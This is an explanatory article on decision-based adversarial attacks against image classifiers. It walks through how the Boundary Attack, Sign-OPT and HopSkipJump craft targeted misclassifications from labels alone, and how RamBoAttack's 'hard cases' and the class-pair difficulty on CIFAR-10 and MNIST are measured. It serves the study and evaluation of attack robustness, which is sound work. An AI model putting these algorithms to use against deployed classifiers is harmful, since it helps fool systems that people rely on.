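# Hard and non-hard starting images in decision-based attacks: why difficulty depends on the source and target classes

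## What is a decision-based attack, and what does the starting image do in it?

An image classifier takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "car", "dog" or "street lamp". A neural network classifier computes a score for every label and returns the one with the highest score. An adversarial example is a picture altered so that the classifier returns a wrong label, ideally so slightly that a person sees no difference. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) gives the example of a network that recognises a tiger cat but returns "bus" after small changes to the pixel values.

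A decision-based attack, also called a hard-label attack, makes adversarial examples by sending pictures to a classifier that returns only a label. In the targeted form, where the attacker wants a particular wrong label, the attack usually starts from a real picture of the wanted class, and the result can depend heavily on which picture that is. Vo, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe (2021) studied this dependence systematically in *RamBoAttack*. They call a pair of pictures a "hard case" if an attack has still not made the change small enough when its query budget runs out.

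### What the attacker can see

A threat model specifies what an attacker knows and may do. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, distinguish three threat models by how much of the classifier the attacker can see. With full access ("white-box"), the attacker has the network's structure and weights and can calculate the gradient, which is the direction in pixel space that raises the score of the wanted label fastest. With access to scores, the attacker can still estimate that direction by repeatedly changing the picture slightly and checking whether the score rises or falls. With labels only, a small change usually gives the attacker no information, because the label stays the same.

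A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, is a list of 3,072 numbers, so it can be treated as a point in a 3,072-dimensional space. The classifier divides this space into regions, each with its own label, and the decision boundary is the surface where the label changes. Cheng, Le and colleagues (2018), in *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack*, show that the function an attacker wants to minimise is continuous when the classifier returns scores, so the attacker can follow its slope. When the classifier returns only labels, the function is constant except for jumps at the boundary, and away from the boundary it gives no indication of which direction to move. A label-only attack therefore has to search close to the boundary, which *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025) still treats as a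 central difficulty.

Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, measured how many more queries an attack needs when the attacker sees less of the classifier's output. They ran targeted attacks on a classifier for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, with the same limit on how much each image could change. The median attack took 11,550 queries when the attacker received the probabilities of all the classes, 49,624 with only the top label and its probability, and about 2.7 million with the top label alone. Later work on label-only attacks considers much smaller budgets. Chen and colleagues capped their attacks at 25,000 queries a year later, and *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) discusses budgets of fewer than 100.

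An outsider often sees only a model's labels. Ilyas and colleagues give the example of photo-tagging applications such as Google Photos, which label a user's pictures without showing any scores. Queries also cost money, and they estimated that a million-query attack would cost about 2,400 dollars at one commercial service's 2018 price.

An attacker can also train a substitute network, attack it with full access, and hope that the result fools the real classifier too. Brendel and colleagues put these transfer attacks in a separate category. The three attacks that Vo and colleagues examined, the Boundary Attack, Sign-OPT and HopSkipJump, use no substitute and rely only on the labels that the real classifier returns.

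### The targeted problem as a formula

In an untargeted attack any wrong label will do. In a targeted attack the attacker names the label in advance. Write $x$ for the source image, which is the correctly classified picture that the attacker wants misclassified, $f$ for the classifier, $y^*$ for the target class and $x^*$ for the adversarial example. Vo and colleagues' version of the targeted problem is then

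$$\min_{x^*} D(x, x^*) \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x^*) = y^*, \quad x^* \in [0,1]^{C \times W \times H}.$$

The goal is to find the picture nearest to the source image among all those the classifier labels $y^*$. $D$ is the $l_2$ distance, the square root of the sum of the squared differences between corresponding pixel values. The last condition ensures that the result is a valid picture, with $C$ colour channels, width $W$, height $H$ and every value between 0 and 1. In the untargeted problem, the first condition becomes $f(x^*) \neq y$, where $y$ is the source image's true label.

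The set-up has hardly changed since. *GuidedRay* (2026) fixes a target class, a limit on how much the image can change and a maximum number of queries, and shows the attacker only the model's top label.

Whether the attack is targeted or untargeted makes a large practical difference. Chen and colleagues ran HopSkipJump on 100 ImageNet photographs against a 50-layer ResNet, a standard network at the time. After 20,000 queries, the median distance from the source image was 0.84 in the untargeted attack and 10.95 in the targeted one. They attributed the gap partly to the stricter goal and partly to the starting image. They had drawn that image at random from the target class, and they suspected it could leave the attack stuck in a bad local minimum.

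### Why the attack begins from an image of the target class

Suppose the attacker started from the source image, a tiger cat, and wanted the label "dalmatian". Every small change would still return "tiger cat", so the attacker would learn nothing about how to reach "dalmatian". For untargeted attacks, Chen and colleagues solve this by blending increasing amounts of random noise into the image until the label changes. This works poorly for targeted attacks, which must reach one particular class out of a thousand.

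A photograph of a dalmatian, on the other hand, already has the right label, so it meets the condition $f(x^*) = y^*$ at the first query. It fails only on distance, since it looks nothing like the cat. The attacker can then shrink the distance, using each returned label to check that the condition still holds. Ilyas and colleagues gave much the same reason for starting their attacks from an image of the target class whenever the classifier reports only its top few classes, since the attack has nothing to work with until the target class appears in the output. The threat model for a targeted attack therefore assumes that the attacker has a suitable image as well as access to the classifier. Vo and colleagues require at least one image of the target class that the classifier labels correctly, and *GuidedRay* allows one or several.

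To make a classifier call a picture of a cat a dalmatian, a decision-based attack starts from a picture of a dalmatian and moves it as close to the cat picture as it can without losing the label "dalmatian". Brendel and colleagues remark that this inverts the logic of nearly all earlier attacks, which started from the unaltered picture and looked for a change that would make the classifier mislabel it.

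Papers add to the confusion by using different names for the two pictures, and in one case the names are exactly reversed. *QEBA* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2020), a refinement of HopSkipJump, calls the starting image the "source-image" and the picture that the result should resemble the "target-image".

| Work | Picture the result should look like | Picture the attack begins from |
|---|---|---|
| Vo and colleagues | source image | starting image |
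| Brendel and colleagues | original image, in places "target image" | sample from the target class |
| Chen and colleagues | original image | initialization image |
| Li and colleagues | target-image | source-image |
| *GuidedRay* | benign input | reference sample |

When introducing the full algorithm, Chen and colleagues' paper also mistakenly assigns the target-class start to the untargeted attack and the noisy start to the targeted one. The description of their experiments assigns them correctly.

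### One run from start to finish

Brendel and colleagues illustrate a run with these two animals: the source image is a tiger cat, the starting image a dalmatian. Sign-OPT and HopSkipJump would open such a run with a binary search along the straight line between the two pictures. (The Boundary Attack gets to the boundary by small steps instead.) Each point on that line is a blend,

$$(1-\alpha)\,\tilde{x} + \alpha\, x,$$

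where $\tilde{x}$ is the starting image, $x$ the source image, and $\alpha$ runs from 0 (all dalmatian) to 1 (all cat). The attacker queries the half-and-half blend. If the label is "dalmatian", the boundary lies nearer the cat and the next query goes to $\alpha = 0.75$. If it is anything else, "tiger cat" or some third class, the next query goes to $\alpha = 0.25$. Each query halves the interval that remains, so ten of them fix $\alpha$ to within a thousandth. The attacker keeps the end of the interval that still has the label "dalmatian".

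The straight line may cross the boundary more than once, and the crossing that binary search finds may not be the nearest to the cat. Cheng, Le and colleagues therefore check points at small regular intervals along a new line before starting the binary search.

The search produces an image like a double exposure, with both animals in it. This image is the first point on the decision boundary, and for a given classifier and search rule, the source image and the starting image determine it completely. The starting image therefore affects where on the boundary, a very large and irregular surface, the rest of the search begins. Vo and colleagues also noticed that edges from the starting image often remain visible in finished adversarial examples.

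The attack then moves along the boundary. Each move must end at a picture that the classifier still labels "dalmatian". Over many moves the picture gets closer to the cat image, until the queries run out or progress stops. In Brendel and colleagues' run, a person would see only a cat after about 10,000 queries, while the classifier still returned "dalmatian".

### How three attacks choose their moves

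The **Boundary Attack**, by Brendel and colleagues, draws a random direction, scales it to a small fraction of the current distance from the source image, and adjusts the resulting point so that it lies exactly as far from the source image as before. This is a sideways step, around a sphere centred on the source image. If the label is still the target class, the attack adds a short step inwards and queries again; if the label changes, it discards the step. Near an almost flat boundary, about half of all sideways steps should keep the label, so the attack shortens them when far fewer than half succeed and lengthens them otherwise. It adjusts the inward step in the same way and has converged when that step has shrunk to zero. The method is simple but slow. It used about 1.2 million queries per image to converge in an untargeted test on ImageNet, though Brendel and colleagues point out that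 the change becomes imperceptible long before that.

**Sign-OPT** searches over directions from the source image. Following earlier work by Cheng, Le and colleagues, it defines $g(\theta)$ as the distance from the source image to the nearest picture of the target class in direction $\theta$. Unlike the label, $g$ usually changes gradually as $\theta$ turns, so an attacker can look for a direction that makes it smaller. Measuring $g$ takes a new binary search, with tens of queries, for every direction, but *Sign-OPT* (Cheng, Singh and colleagues, 2019) found that one query is enough to learn whether $g$ goes up or down. The attack turns $\theta$ slightly, moves the old distance $g(\theta)$ from the source image in the new direction, and queries the label there. If the label is the target class, the boundary is no further away in the new direction. The attack tries 200 random turns, adds those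 that reach the target class, subtracts the rest, and turns $\theta$ towards the result. The starting image sets the first direction, which runs from the source image towards it. In their targeted tests, Cheng, Singh and colleagues computed this direction from 100 training images of the target class and gave every attack they compared the same one.

**HopSkipJump** estimates a gradient from many labels at once. At a boundary point $x_t$ it adds $B$ tiny random changes $\delta u_1, \dots, \delta u_B$, asks for the label of each result, and averages the directions:

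$$\hat{v} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} \phi(x_t + \delta u_b)\, u_b,$$

where $\phi$ is $+1$ if the label is the target class and $-1$ if it is not. (Chen and colleagues also subtract the average of the $\phi$ values, to reduce noise.) The vector $\hat{v}$ points roughly straight into the target region. The attack takes a long step that way, halves the step until the label is right, and then runs a binary search back towards the source image. Going deeper into dalmatian territory in order to get closer to the cat sounds perverse, but on a flat boundary the geometry is simple: the line back to the cat now crosses the boundary nearer to the spot directly opposite the cat, which is the closest point there is. The estimate itself is crude. $B$ starts at 100 and grows as the run goes on, and Li and colleagues calculate that for an ordinary ImageNet picture, with its 150,528 values, 100 queries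 give an expected cosine of only about 0.02 between the estimated and the true direction, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. The attack works because a great many slightly better than random steps add up.

### Distortion, query budget and attack success rate

Distortion is the distance $D(x, x^*)$ between the source image and the adversarial example. The same distortion is a larger change per value in a smaller picture, so Chen and colleagues give a conversion that divides it by the square root of the number of values in the picture and multiplies by 255, the usual range of a pixel value. A distortion of 0.9 on a picture from CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes, is about 4 steps out of 255 per value. The median of 10.95 in the targeted ImageNet test is about 7 steps.

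The query budget is the number of labels that the attacker may ask for, and every query counts, including those that the binary searches use up. A trial is one run of one attack on one source image, one target class and one starting image. Take an invented trial on CIFAR-10, with a car as the source image and a dog as the starting image:

| Queries used | Distortion |
|---|---|
| 0 (the dog itself) | 16 |
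| 12 (first boundary point) | 8.5 |
| 1,000 | 2.4 |
| 10,000 | 0.7 |
| 50,000 | 0.6 |

The trial succeeds with a distortion threshold of 0.9 and a budget of 50,000 queries. It fails if the budget is reduced to 1,000 queries, and it fails on either budget if the threshold is 0.5. The attack success rate is the share of trials that succeed. If 83 of 100 trials end at or below a distortion of 0.9 within 50,000 queries, the rate for that threshold and budget is 83%.

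The success rate of a targeted decision-based attack has to be reported with the distortion and the number of queries. Cheng and colleagues observe that such an attack holds an image with the wanted label from its first query to its last. An attacker who stops at any moment still has an adversarial example in the formal sense, even if it is plainly a photograph of a dog. Cheng, Le and colleagues could therefore report a 100% success rate for every attack they compared, and the attacks differed only in distortion and number of queries.

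## What counts as a hard case, and how are hard cases found?

Vo and colleagues define a hard case as a pair of one source image and one starting image on which a given attack, with a set query budget, fails to bring the distortion below a chosen threshold. Write $d_A(x, \tilde{x}; Q)$ for the smallest distortion that attack $A$ has reached after $Q$ queries, with source image $x$ and starting image $\tilde{x}$. The pair is a hard case for $A$ if

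$$d_A(x, \tilde{x}; Q) \geq \varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the threshold. The label "hard" therefore depends on four things: the attack, the pair of images, the threshold and the budget. For most of their work on CIFAR-10, Vo and colleagues set the threshold at 0.9 and the budget at 50,000 queries.

Whether a pair counts as hard also depends on the classifier, which the definition doesn't mention. Two networks trained on the same photographs have somewhat different decision boundaries, so a pair that is hard on one may not be hard on the other. Vo and colleagues found their CIFAR-10 hard cases on a single small network with four convolutional layers (layers that respond to local patterns in a picture).

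### What happens when one ingredient changes

Which of two image pairs is harder can depend on the attack. Vo and colleagues attacked a photograph of a car, with "dog" as the target class, starting from each of two dog pictures. The Boundary Attack got closer to the car from the first dog, while Sign-OPT and HopSkipJump got closer from the second. In an ImageNet example that they present as non-hard, Sign-OPT and HopSkipJump could get a white stork classified as a "digital watch" with little distortion, but the Boundary Attack did badly on the same two pictures.

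Changing the starting image can also change whether a case counts as hard. When Vo and colleagues replaced the watch with a goldfish, and so changed the target class, the same stork became a hard case, even though they allowed 100,000 queries instead of 50,000.

An attacker can always keep the best image found so far, so $d_A$ never rises during a run. Raising the threshold or the budget can therefore make a hard case non-hard, but never the reverse. With a threshold of 0.9, the invented trial in the previous section is a hard case on a budget of 1,000 queries but not on a budget of 10,000.

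The number of pairs that stop being hard as the query budget grows varies a good deal between attacks. In one test on 900 CIFAR-10 pairs, Vo and colleagues counted how often each attack reached a distortion of 0.3, a much stricter threshold. The Boundary Attack's success rate rose from 22.6% after 25,000 queries to 45.2% after 50,000, so doubling the budget made about 200 pairs stop being hard at that threshold. HopSkipJump's rate rose only from 50.8% to 55.3%. For some pairs, extra queries make no difference. In Vo and colleagues' example of a car image meant to be misclassified as "dog", the distortion did not improve even after 100,000 queries.

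### The exhaustive test on CIFAR-10

To find hard cases without guessing in advance where they might be, Vo and colleagues tried every test image against every other class. The CIFAR-10 test set has 1,000 images in each of ten classes. Each image served as the source image nine times, once for each of the other classes, which gives

$$10 \times 1{,}000 \times 9 = 90{,}000$$

trials per attack. At 50,000 queries per trial, one attack can use up to 4.5 billion queries. Vo and colleagues report results for five attacks: the Boundary Attack, Sign-OPT, HopSkipJump and two versions of their own RamBoAttack, which adds changes to small blocks of pixels. That makes up to 22.5 billion queries altogether.

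The experiments ran on two graphics cards. The paper's table of computing times gives 627 hours for the exhaustive test, about a third of the 1,826 hours for the whole study, though elsewhere the paper puts the total at about 1,742 hours. If the 627 hours cover all five attacks, the cards processed roughly 10,000 queries a second, which is plausible only because the network and the pictures are so small. On a commercial service, 4.5 billion queries would cost nearly 11 million dollars at the 2018 price that Ilyas and colleagues estimated, so a search on this scale is practical only for someone who has a copy of the classifier.

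The test covers every combination of source image and target class, but uses only one starting image for each. Vo and colleagues saw no effective way to identify a good starting image in advance, so they adopted the procedure from the earlier OPT and Sign-OPT papers. In the OPT paper, Cheng, Le and colleagues choose an initial direction that points from the source image towards an image of another class. Vo and colleagues' diagram of their protocol shows the attacker selecting the best starting image from a pool of candidates for each target class.

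The exhaustive test covers 90,000 pairs of a source image and a starting image from another class, a thousandth of the 90 million pairs that the CIFAR-10 test set alone allows. If choosing the starting image from a pool helps at all, these trials had better starting images than an attacker with only one picture of the target class would have. Hard cases may therefore be more common for that attacker than the exhaustive counts suggest.

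The figure of 90,000 also looks nominal. The threat model requires a source image that the classifier labels correctly, and the network mislabels some of the 10,000 test images. Cheng, Singh and colleagues, whose network design Vo and colleagues reuse, report an accuracy of 82.5%. With the same accuracy, about 8,250 images would qualify, giving about 74,000 proper trials. Including mislabeled images would slightly lower the share of hard cases, because a car image that the network already classifies as a dog needs no attack to reach that target class.

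For other datasets, the protocol takes $n$ source images and $m$ target classes per image, so evaluating each attack takes at most $n \times m \times Q$ queries, where $Q$ is the query limit per trial. On ImageNet, even with one source image per class, testing against all 999 other classes would take 999,000 trials and up to 50 billion queries on a much larger network, so Vo and colleagues used smaller samples.

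### How the sets were put together

An exhaustive test takes too much computation to repeat for every new attack, so Vo and colleagues assembled smaller sets of pairs for direct comparisons. They chose the pairs in every set based on the distortion after 50,000 queries.

| Set | Pairs | Attacks that decided the label | Distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (CIFAR-10, hard) | 400 | Boundary Attack | 0.9 or more |
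| B (CIFAR-10, hard) | 400 | Sign-OPT and HopSkipJump | 0.9 or more |
| C (CIFAR-10, non-hard) | 400 | all three of these | 0.6 or less |
| D (CIFAR-10, hard) | 115 | RamBoAttack | 0.9 or more |
| ImageNet, hard | 120 | Sign-OPT and HopSkipJump | 15 or more |
| ImageNet, non-hard | 120 | not named | 7 or less |

Sets A and B contain pairs on which older attacks had failed, which gives a new attack an advantage from the start. As a check on the other sets, Vo and colleagues built set D from pairs on which RamBoAttack itself had failed, to see whether the older attacks would do better on them. Set D is smaller because RamBoAttack had far fewer hard cases.

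Some pairs are neither hard nor non-hard, such as a CIFAR-10 pair that ends at 0.75 or an ImageNet pair that ends at 10. Leaving them out gives a clear contrast between pairs on which an attack plainly fails and pairs on which it plainly works, but it also excludes the middle of the range, where an improvement to an attack might matter most. An average over sets B and C together would be a poor guide to how an attack does on ordinary pairs, because the 400 to 400 split is a choice unrelated to how often hard cases occur.

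Vo and colleagues say that pairs had to meet the thresholds to enter a set, but they do not explain how they chose 400 pairs from all those that did. If most of the pairs in set B came from a few combinations of classes, results on the set would mostly reflect those combinations.

### Where to draw the line

The thresholds are conventions. Vo and colleagues speak of a "desirable threshold" and defend their range of values by pointing to earlier results. The Sign-OPT and HopSkipJump papers reported distortions below 0.3 after 10,000 queries, so a threshold of 0.7 or more should be easy to meet with 50,000. This is a reasonable argument for calling a result of 0.9 poor, but not for choosing 0.9 as the threshold over 0.8 or 1.0.

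The choice of threshold changes how large RamBoAttack's advantage appears, even when the runs are the same. Vo and colleagues counted hard cases at thresholds from 0.7 to 1.1, and RamBoAttack had fewer than Sign-OPT and HopSkipJump at every threshold. It had about a tenth as many at 0.9 and above, about a fifth as many at 0.8, and about half as many at 0.7. A curve of counts over many thresholds is therefore more informative than a count at a single threshold.

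The thresholds also don't carry over from one dataset to the other. Converted to steps per pixel value as in the previous section, a distortion of 0.9 on CIFAR-10 is about 4.1 steps out of 255. On an ImageNet picture with 150,528 values, a distortion of 15 is about 9.9 steps and a distortion of 7 is about 4.6. An ImageNet pair can therefore count as non-hard even when its change per value is larger than the change that makes a CIFAR-10 pair hard.

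The two thresholds for "hard" look more alike when compared with the distortion that attacks usually reach on each dataset. On Vo and colleagues' class-balanced test sets, Sign-OPT and HopSkipJump ended at a median distortion of about 0.27 on CIFAR-10 and between 4.9 and 5.9 on ImageNet. Both thresholds are about three times the usual result. The limits for "non-hard" are less consistent, since 0.6 is more than twice the CIFAR-10 median, while 7 is only 1.2 to 1.4 times the ImageNet medians. Thresholds based on the median would mean the same thing on every dataset, though they would change with the attack used to set them.

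### One run can give the wrong label

All three of the older attacks draw random directions, so two runs on the same pair can end at different distortions. Vo and colleagues demonstrate this in a toy problem with two-dimensional "pictures", running each attack 100,000 times from the same starting point and changing only the random seed. HopSkipJump reached the closest possible point in only 2.5% of the runs. With a suitable threshold, the same pair would count as a hard case in almost all of the runs but not in the rest.

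The exhaustive protocol runs the attack once on each pair. One run is enough for a pair on which the attack nearly always fails, but if a pair ends above the threshold about half the time, whether it is labeled hard depends on chance. In a hypothetical example, 2,000 of the 90,000 pairs are hard in every run and another 10,000 are hard in half of all runs. A single pass would list about 7,000 hard cases, made up of the 2,000 consistently hard pairs and about 5,000 of the others. If the same attack then ran on those 7,000 pairs again with new random seeds, about 2,500 would end below the threshold, and the attack would appear to have solved more than a third of its hard cases even though it had not changed.

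Any new attack benefits from the same effect when it is compared with an old attack's original results on the old attack's hard set. Set B partly reduces this effect because it includes a pair only if Sign-OPT and HopSkipJump both failed on it. If each attack fails on a pair by chance half the time, independently of the other, the pair enters Set B only a quarter of the time. Set A lacks this safeguard because it relies on the Boundary Attack alone.

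Repeated runs would show which pairs are consistently hard, and they need not cover all 90,000. Ten new runs of one attack on the 400 pairs in set B would take at most 200 million queries, less than 5% of what the exhaustive test took for that attack. Each pair would have a failure rate instead of a yes-or-no label, and researchers could keep only the pairs that fail in, say, nine runs out of ten.

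### Hard for one attack, or for every attack?

The definition covers two situations that call for different responses. In the first, the model assigns no image near the source to the target class, so every attack must end with a large distortion. In the second, such an image exists, but the attack missed it. The final distortion alone can't distinguish the two, because each run gives only an upper bound on the true minimum distance, which a better attack may later lower.

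Comparing results from different starting images is sometimes enough to tell the two apart. The distance from the car to the closest picture labelled "dog" doesn't depend on where the attack begins. If one dog picture leads to a distortion of 2 and another to 0.4, with the same car and the same classifier, then the search failed in the first case. This is why the definition has to include the starting image. A definition based only on the source image and the target class would describe a property of the classifier, while Vo and colleagues wanted to find out where particular attacks fail.

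When an attack is weak, most pairs can count as hard. On the class-balanced ImageNet test set, the Boundary Attack's median distortion after 50,000 queries was 20.7, so more than half of the pairs would be hard cases for it at a threshold of 15. Vo and colleagues did not build an ImageNet hard set for the Boundary Attack because it could not efficiently reach low distortions on images of that size.

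*BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023), a large comparison of attacks that use only a model's outputs, ranks individual images by how many queries an untargeted attack needs and calls the top 30% "hard". This method fixes the distortion limit and measures the number of queries, whereas Vo and colleagues fix the number of queries and measure the remaining distortion.

The two methods can rank the same pairs in opposite order. For example, one pair might reach a distortion of 0.9 after 2,000 queries and then level off at 0.8, while another needs 20,000 queries to reach 0.9 but ends at 0.3. The first pair is easier when measured by queries to 0.9 but harder when measured by final distortion. Final distortion is the better guide to whether an attack gets stuck, since a slow run and a stuck run can both use many queries.

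Ranking also fixes the share of hard images in advance. If an attack improves on every image by the same factor, 30% of the images are still "hard" afterwards. With a fixed distortion threshold, the number of hard images can fall, so a threshold is more useful for tracking progress between attacks.

### What Vo and colleagues released

Vo, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe say in their paper that they release all the sets they constructed so that later studies can use them. In their abstract for the 2022 Network and Distributed System Security Symposium, they also promise to release the attack, test samples and other artifacts as open source. Their project page, *RamBoAttack Against Deep Neural Network* (2022), links to a GitHub repository and shows the stork examples, but it has no lists of pairs to download.

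To reuse a set, another researcher needs the same classifier and must know which two images make up each pair. The ImageNet classifier is easy to get, because Vo and colleagues attacked a pretrained ResNet-50 from a public software library. For CIFAR-10 they used a published network design, but training that design again produces a new network with its own decision boundary. Without the original weights, a researcher would have to rerun the older attacks to find out which of the hard and non-hard labels in sets A to D still hold.

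## Does difficulty follow the pair of classes?

Difficulty follows the pair of classes to some extent. In tests with several kinds of attack, attacks fail far more often on some class pairs than on others. However, the pattern changes with the classifier and the attack, and the counts that Vo and colleagues published for decision-based attacks don't separate the effect of the two classes from the effect of the particular pictures.

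### Hard cases by class pair on CIFAR-10

Vo and colleagues sorted the hard cases from their exhaustive test into grids, with the source class on one axis and the target class on the other. Each cell, such as car to dog, covers 1,000 trials, so a count of 50 would mean that the attack failed on 5% of them. They drew 15 grids, one for each of five attacks at thresholds of 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0. The thresholds are applied to the same runs, so a class pair that stands out at all three hasn't been tested three times independently.

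In the main text, they write that "specific classes and/or samples from classes" are harder to attack, which leaves open whether the difficulty comes from the class or the individual image. In an appendix on test sets, they make the stronger claim that hard cases occur more often with specific pairs of classes.

The counts appear only in the figures. In the text, Vo and colleagues don't say which pair of classes is hardest, whether dog to car is about as hard as car to dog, or whether the same pairs are hard for all three older attacks. Sign-OPT and HopSkipJump share the 400 hard image pairs in set B, but the text doesn't include how those image pairs are distributed across the classes.

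Counting hard cases also exaggerates the differences between class pairs, because the count depends only on the worst results. Suppose the median final distortion is 0.27 in one cell, the usual result for Sign-OPT and HopSkipJump on CIFAR-10, and 0.33 in another. If the natural logarithm of the distortion follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.6 in both cells, about 22 of the 1,000 trials in the first cell end above 0.9, compared with about 47 in the second. The second cell's median is 22% higher, but its count of hard cases is about twice as high.

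On the same grid, RamBoAttack had about a tenth as many hard cases as the older attacks at a threshold of 0.9. So for most of the older attacks' hard cases, there was an image with the target label within 0.9 of the source image, and a high count does not necessarily mean that the two classes are too far apart. The class pair may still have mattered by giving the boundary a shape that is difficult to search.

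### A hardness measure from handwritten digits

Researchers had already compared class pairs using attacks with full access to the network. In *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) attacked a small network that recognises handwritten digits from MNIST, a set of 28-by-28-pixel images with bright strokes on a dark background. Their attack calculates how each pixel affects the network's output for each digit. It then finds the two pixels that together do most to raise the target digit's output and lower the others, and sets both to full brightness. It repeats this until the label changes or it reaches a limit on the number of pixels changed. The attack needs no starting image, and distortion is measured as the share of pixels changed.

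The experiment used 10,000 test images, each with all nine wrong digits as targets, for a total of 90,000 trials. When the attack could change at most 14.5% of the pixels, 97% of the trials succeeded, and a successful trial changed about 32 of the 784 pixels.

Images of 0, 2 and 8 were hard to turn into other digits, while images of 1, 7 and 9 were easy. As targets, 1 and 7 were very hard to reach, and 0, 8 and 9 were easy. The attack can only brighten pixels, which probably explains part of the contrast between 1 and 8. Adding strokes to a 1 can produce an 8, but turning an 8 into a 1 would naturally mean removing strokes.

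To combine success rate and distortion in a single number, Papernot and colleagues define the hardness of target class $t$ for source class $s$ as

$$H(s,t) = \int_{\tau} \varepsilon(s,t,\tau)\, d\tau,$$

where $\tau$ is a success rate and $\varepsilon(s,t,\tau)$ is the average distortion that goes with it. On a graph with the success rate along the bottom and the distortion up the side, $H$ is the area under the curve. A class pair is hard if each gain in success costs a lot of distortion.

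An experiment gives only a few points on this curve, so they estimate the area with the trapezoidal rule. They ran the attack with $K = 9$ limits on distortion, from 0.3% to 38.3% of the pixels. Each limit $k$ gives a success rate $\tau_k$ and an average distortion $\varepsilon_k$. Straight lines between neighbouring points divide the area into trapezoids, each as wide as the gain in success rate and as high as the average of the two distortions:

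$$H \approx \frac{1}{2}\sum_{k=1}^{8} (\varepsilon_k + \varepsilon_{k+1})(\tau_{k+1} - \tau_k).$$

For example, an invented class pair might have success rates of 20%, 60% and 90% at average distortions of 2%, 4% and 6% of the pixels. The two trapezoids have areas of 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 and 0.3 × 5 = 1.5, so the hardness is 2.7.

The measure understates difficulty when an attack nearly always fails, because the sum covers only the success rates that the attack reaches. If the success rate rises from 0 to only 2%, at an average distortion of 12%, the hardness is 0.24, and an almost impossible class pair looks easy. Papernot and colleagues largely avoid the problem because their attack rarely fails under a generous limit. Anyone using the measure for decision-based attacks with a strict threshold should count each failed trial at the maximum distortion.

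### Leaving the source class

Papernot and colleagues also tracked the class probabilities during the attack and found that most of the extra distortion on hard class pairs was needed to leave the source class. Once the label had changed, reaching the target took about as much further distortion on hard pairs as on easy ones. They connect this with the network's confidence, which is higher for some source classes than for others.

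Confidence in the source class can't fully explain the difficulty. The same images of an 8 were used for all nine targets, but distortions were highest when the target was 1. The attack chooses which pixels to change based on the target, so the number of changes it needs to leave the source class also depends on the target.

A decision-based attack starts from an image that already has the target label, so it never has to leave the source class. Confidence could still matter if a confident classifier's boundary lies far from the source image in every direction. In that case, the CIFAR-10 grids should show source classes that are hard with every target, not just isolated hard cells.

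Papernot and colleagues also wanted to predict hardness without running the attack. For an image $X$ and a target class $t$, they define the adversarial distance as

$$A(X,t) = 1 - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i} \mathbf{1}\big[S(X,t)_i > 0\big],$$

where $M$ is the number of pixels and $S(X,t)_i$ is above zero if brightening pixel $i$ would help at the first step. (In practice they count pairs of pixels.) A value near 1 means that few changes would help, so the image should be hard to turn into the target. Averaged over 1,000 images, the adversarial distance gave a grid that resembled the hardness grid, although they compared the two by eye and gave no correlation.

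Unlike $H$, the adversarial distance applies to a single image, so it could show how much images of the same class differ. Calculating it requires the network's gradients, which are available to a researcher with a copy of the classifier but not to an attacker who sees only labels.

### Which digits turn into which

Wei, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning*, used the same type of attack on MNIST with their own network and a limit of 15% of the pixels. The table gives their success rates as rounded percentages, with averages recalculated from the individual rates.

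| From \ to | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 3 | 97 | 4 | 21 | 15 | 5 | 31 | 35 | 17 | 25 |
| 1 | 0 | – | 86 | 84 | 42 | 50 | 3 | 69 | 97 | 51 | 53 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | – | 29 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 14 | 24 | 0 | 8 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 48 | – | 1 | 14 | 0 | 13 | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| 4 | 0 | 19 | 63 | 16 | – | 15 | 1 | 77 | 39 | 17 | 27 |
| 5 | 1 | 25 | 8 | 59 | 3 | – | 4 | 22 | 48 | 11 | 20 |
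| 6 | 4 | 18 | 82 | 22 | 62 | 38 | – | 18 | 63 | 12 | 35 |
| 7 | 0 | 3 | 64 | 56 | 3 | 13 | 0 | – | 32 | 21 | 21 |
| 8 | 0 | 9 | 86 | 58 | 7 | 32 | 2 | 11 | – | 2 | 23 |
| 9 | 1 | 8 | 61 | 76 | 39 | 0 | 0 | 94 | 83 | – | 40 |
| Average | 1 | 10 | 66 | 45 | 20 | 20 | 2 | 39 | 48 | 16 | 26 |

(For 5 to 2, Wei and colleagues give 8% in their table but 25% in their text.)

A 1 was easy to turn into an 8 (97%) or a 2 (86%), but almost impossible to turn into a 6 (3%) or a 0 (0.1%). Distortion followed the same order. Turning a 1 into an 8 changed 2.9% of the pixels on average, while attempts to turn it into a 0 used the full 15%.

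The table is far from symmetric. The attack turned 94% of 9s into 7s but only 21% of 7s into 9s. Across all 45 pairs of digits, the success rates in the two directions correlate at about −0.4, so a pair that is easy one way tends to be hard the other way.

"Difficulty follows the class pair" could mean that some source classes are hard to leave, that some target classes are hard to reach, or that particular combinations are hard. The table allows a rough split. A model with one number per source digit and one per target digit, added together, accounts for 68% of the variation among the 90 success rates. The target digit alone accounts for 52% and the source digit alone for 20%. (The two overlap slightly because the diagonal is empty.)

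The other 32% comes from particular combinations of source and target. The model predicts a success rate of 32% for 9 to 5, based on the averages for 9 as a source and 5 as a target, but the attack succeeded in 0.3% of trials. For 9 to 7, it predicts 51%, and the actual rate was 94%. With roughly 1,000 images per digit, random variation in which images were chosen explains very little of these gaps.

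### The pattern changes with the network

Two studies disagree about several digits. Papernot and colleagues found that 0 was one of the easiest targets and 7 one of the hardest, whereas Wei and colleagues later found that 0 was the hardest and 7 the fourth easiest. Both studies found that 1 and 9 were easy sources and that 8 was an easy target.

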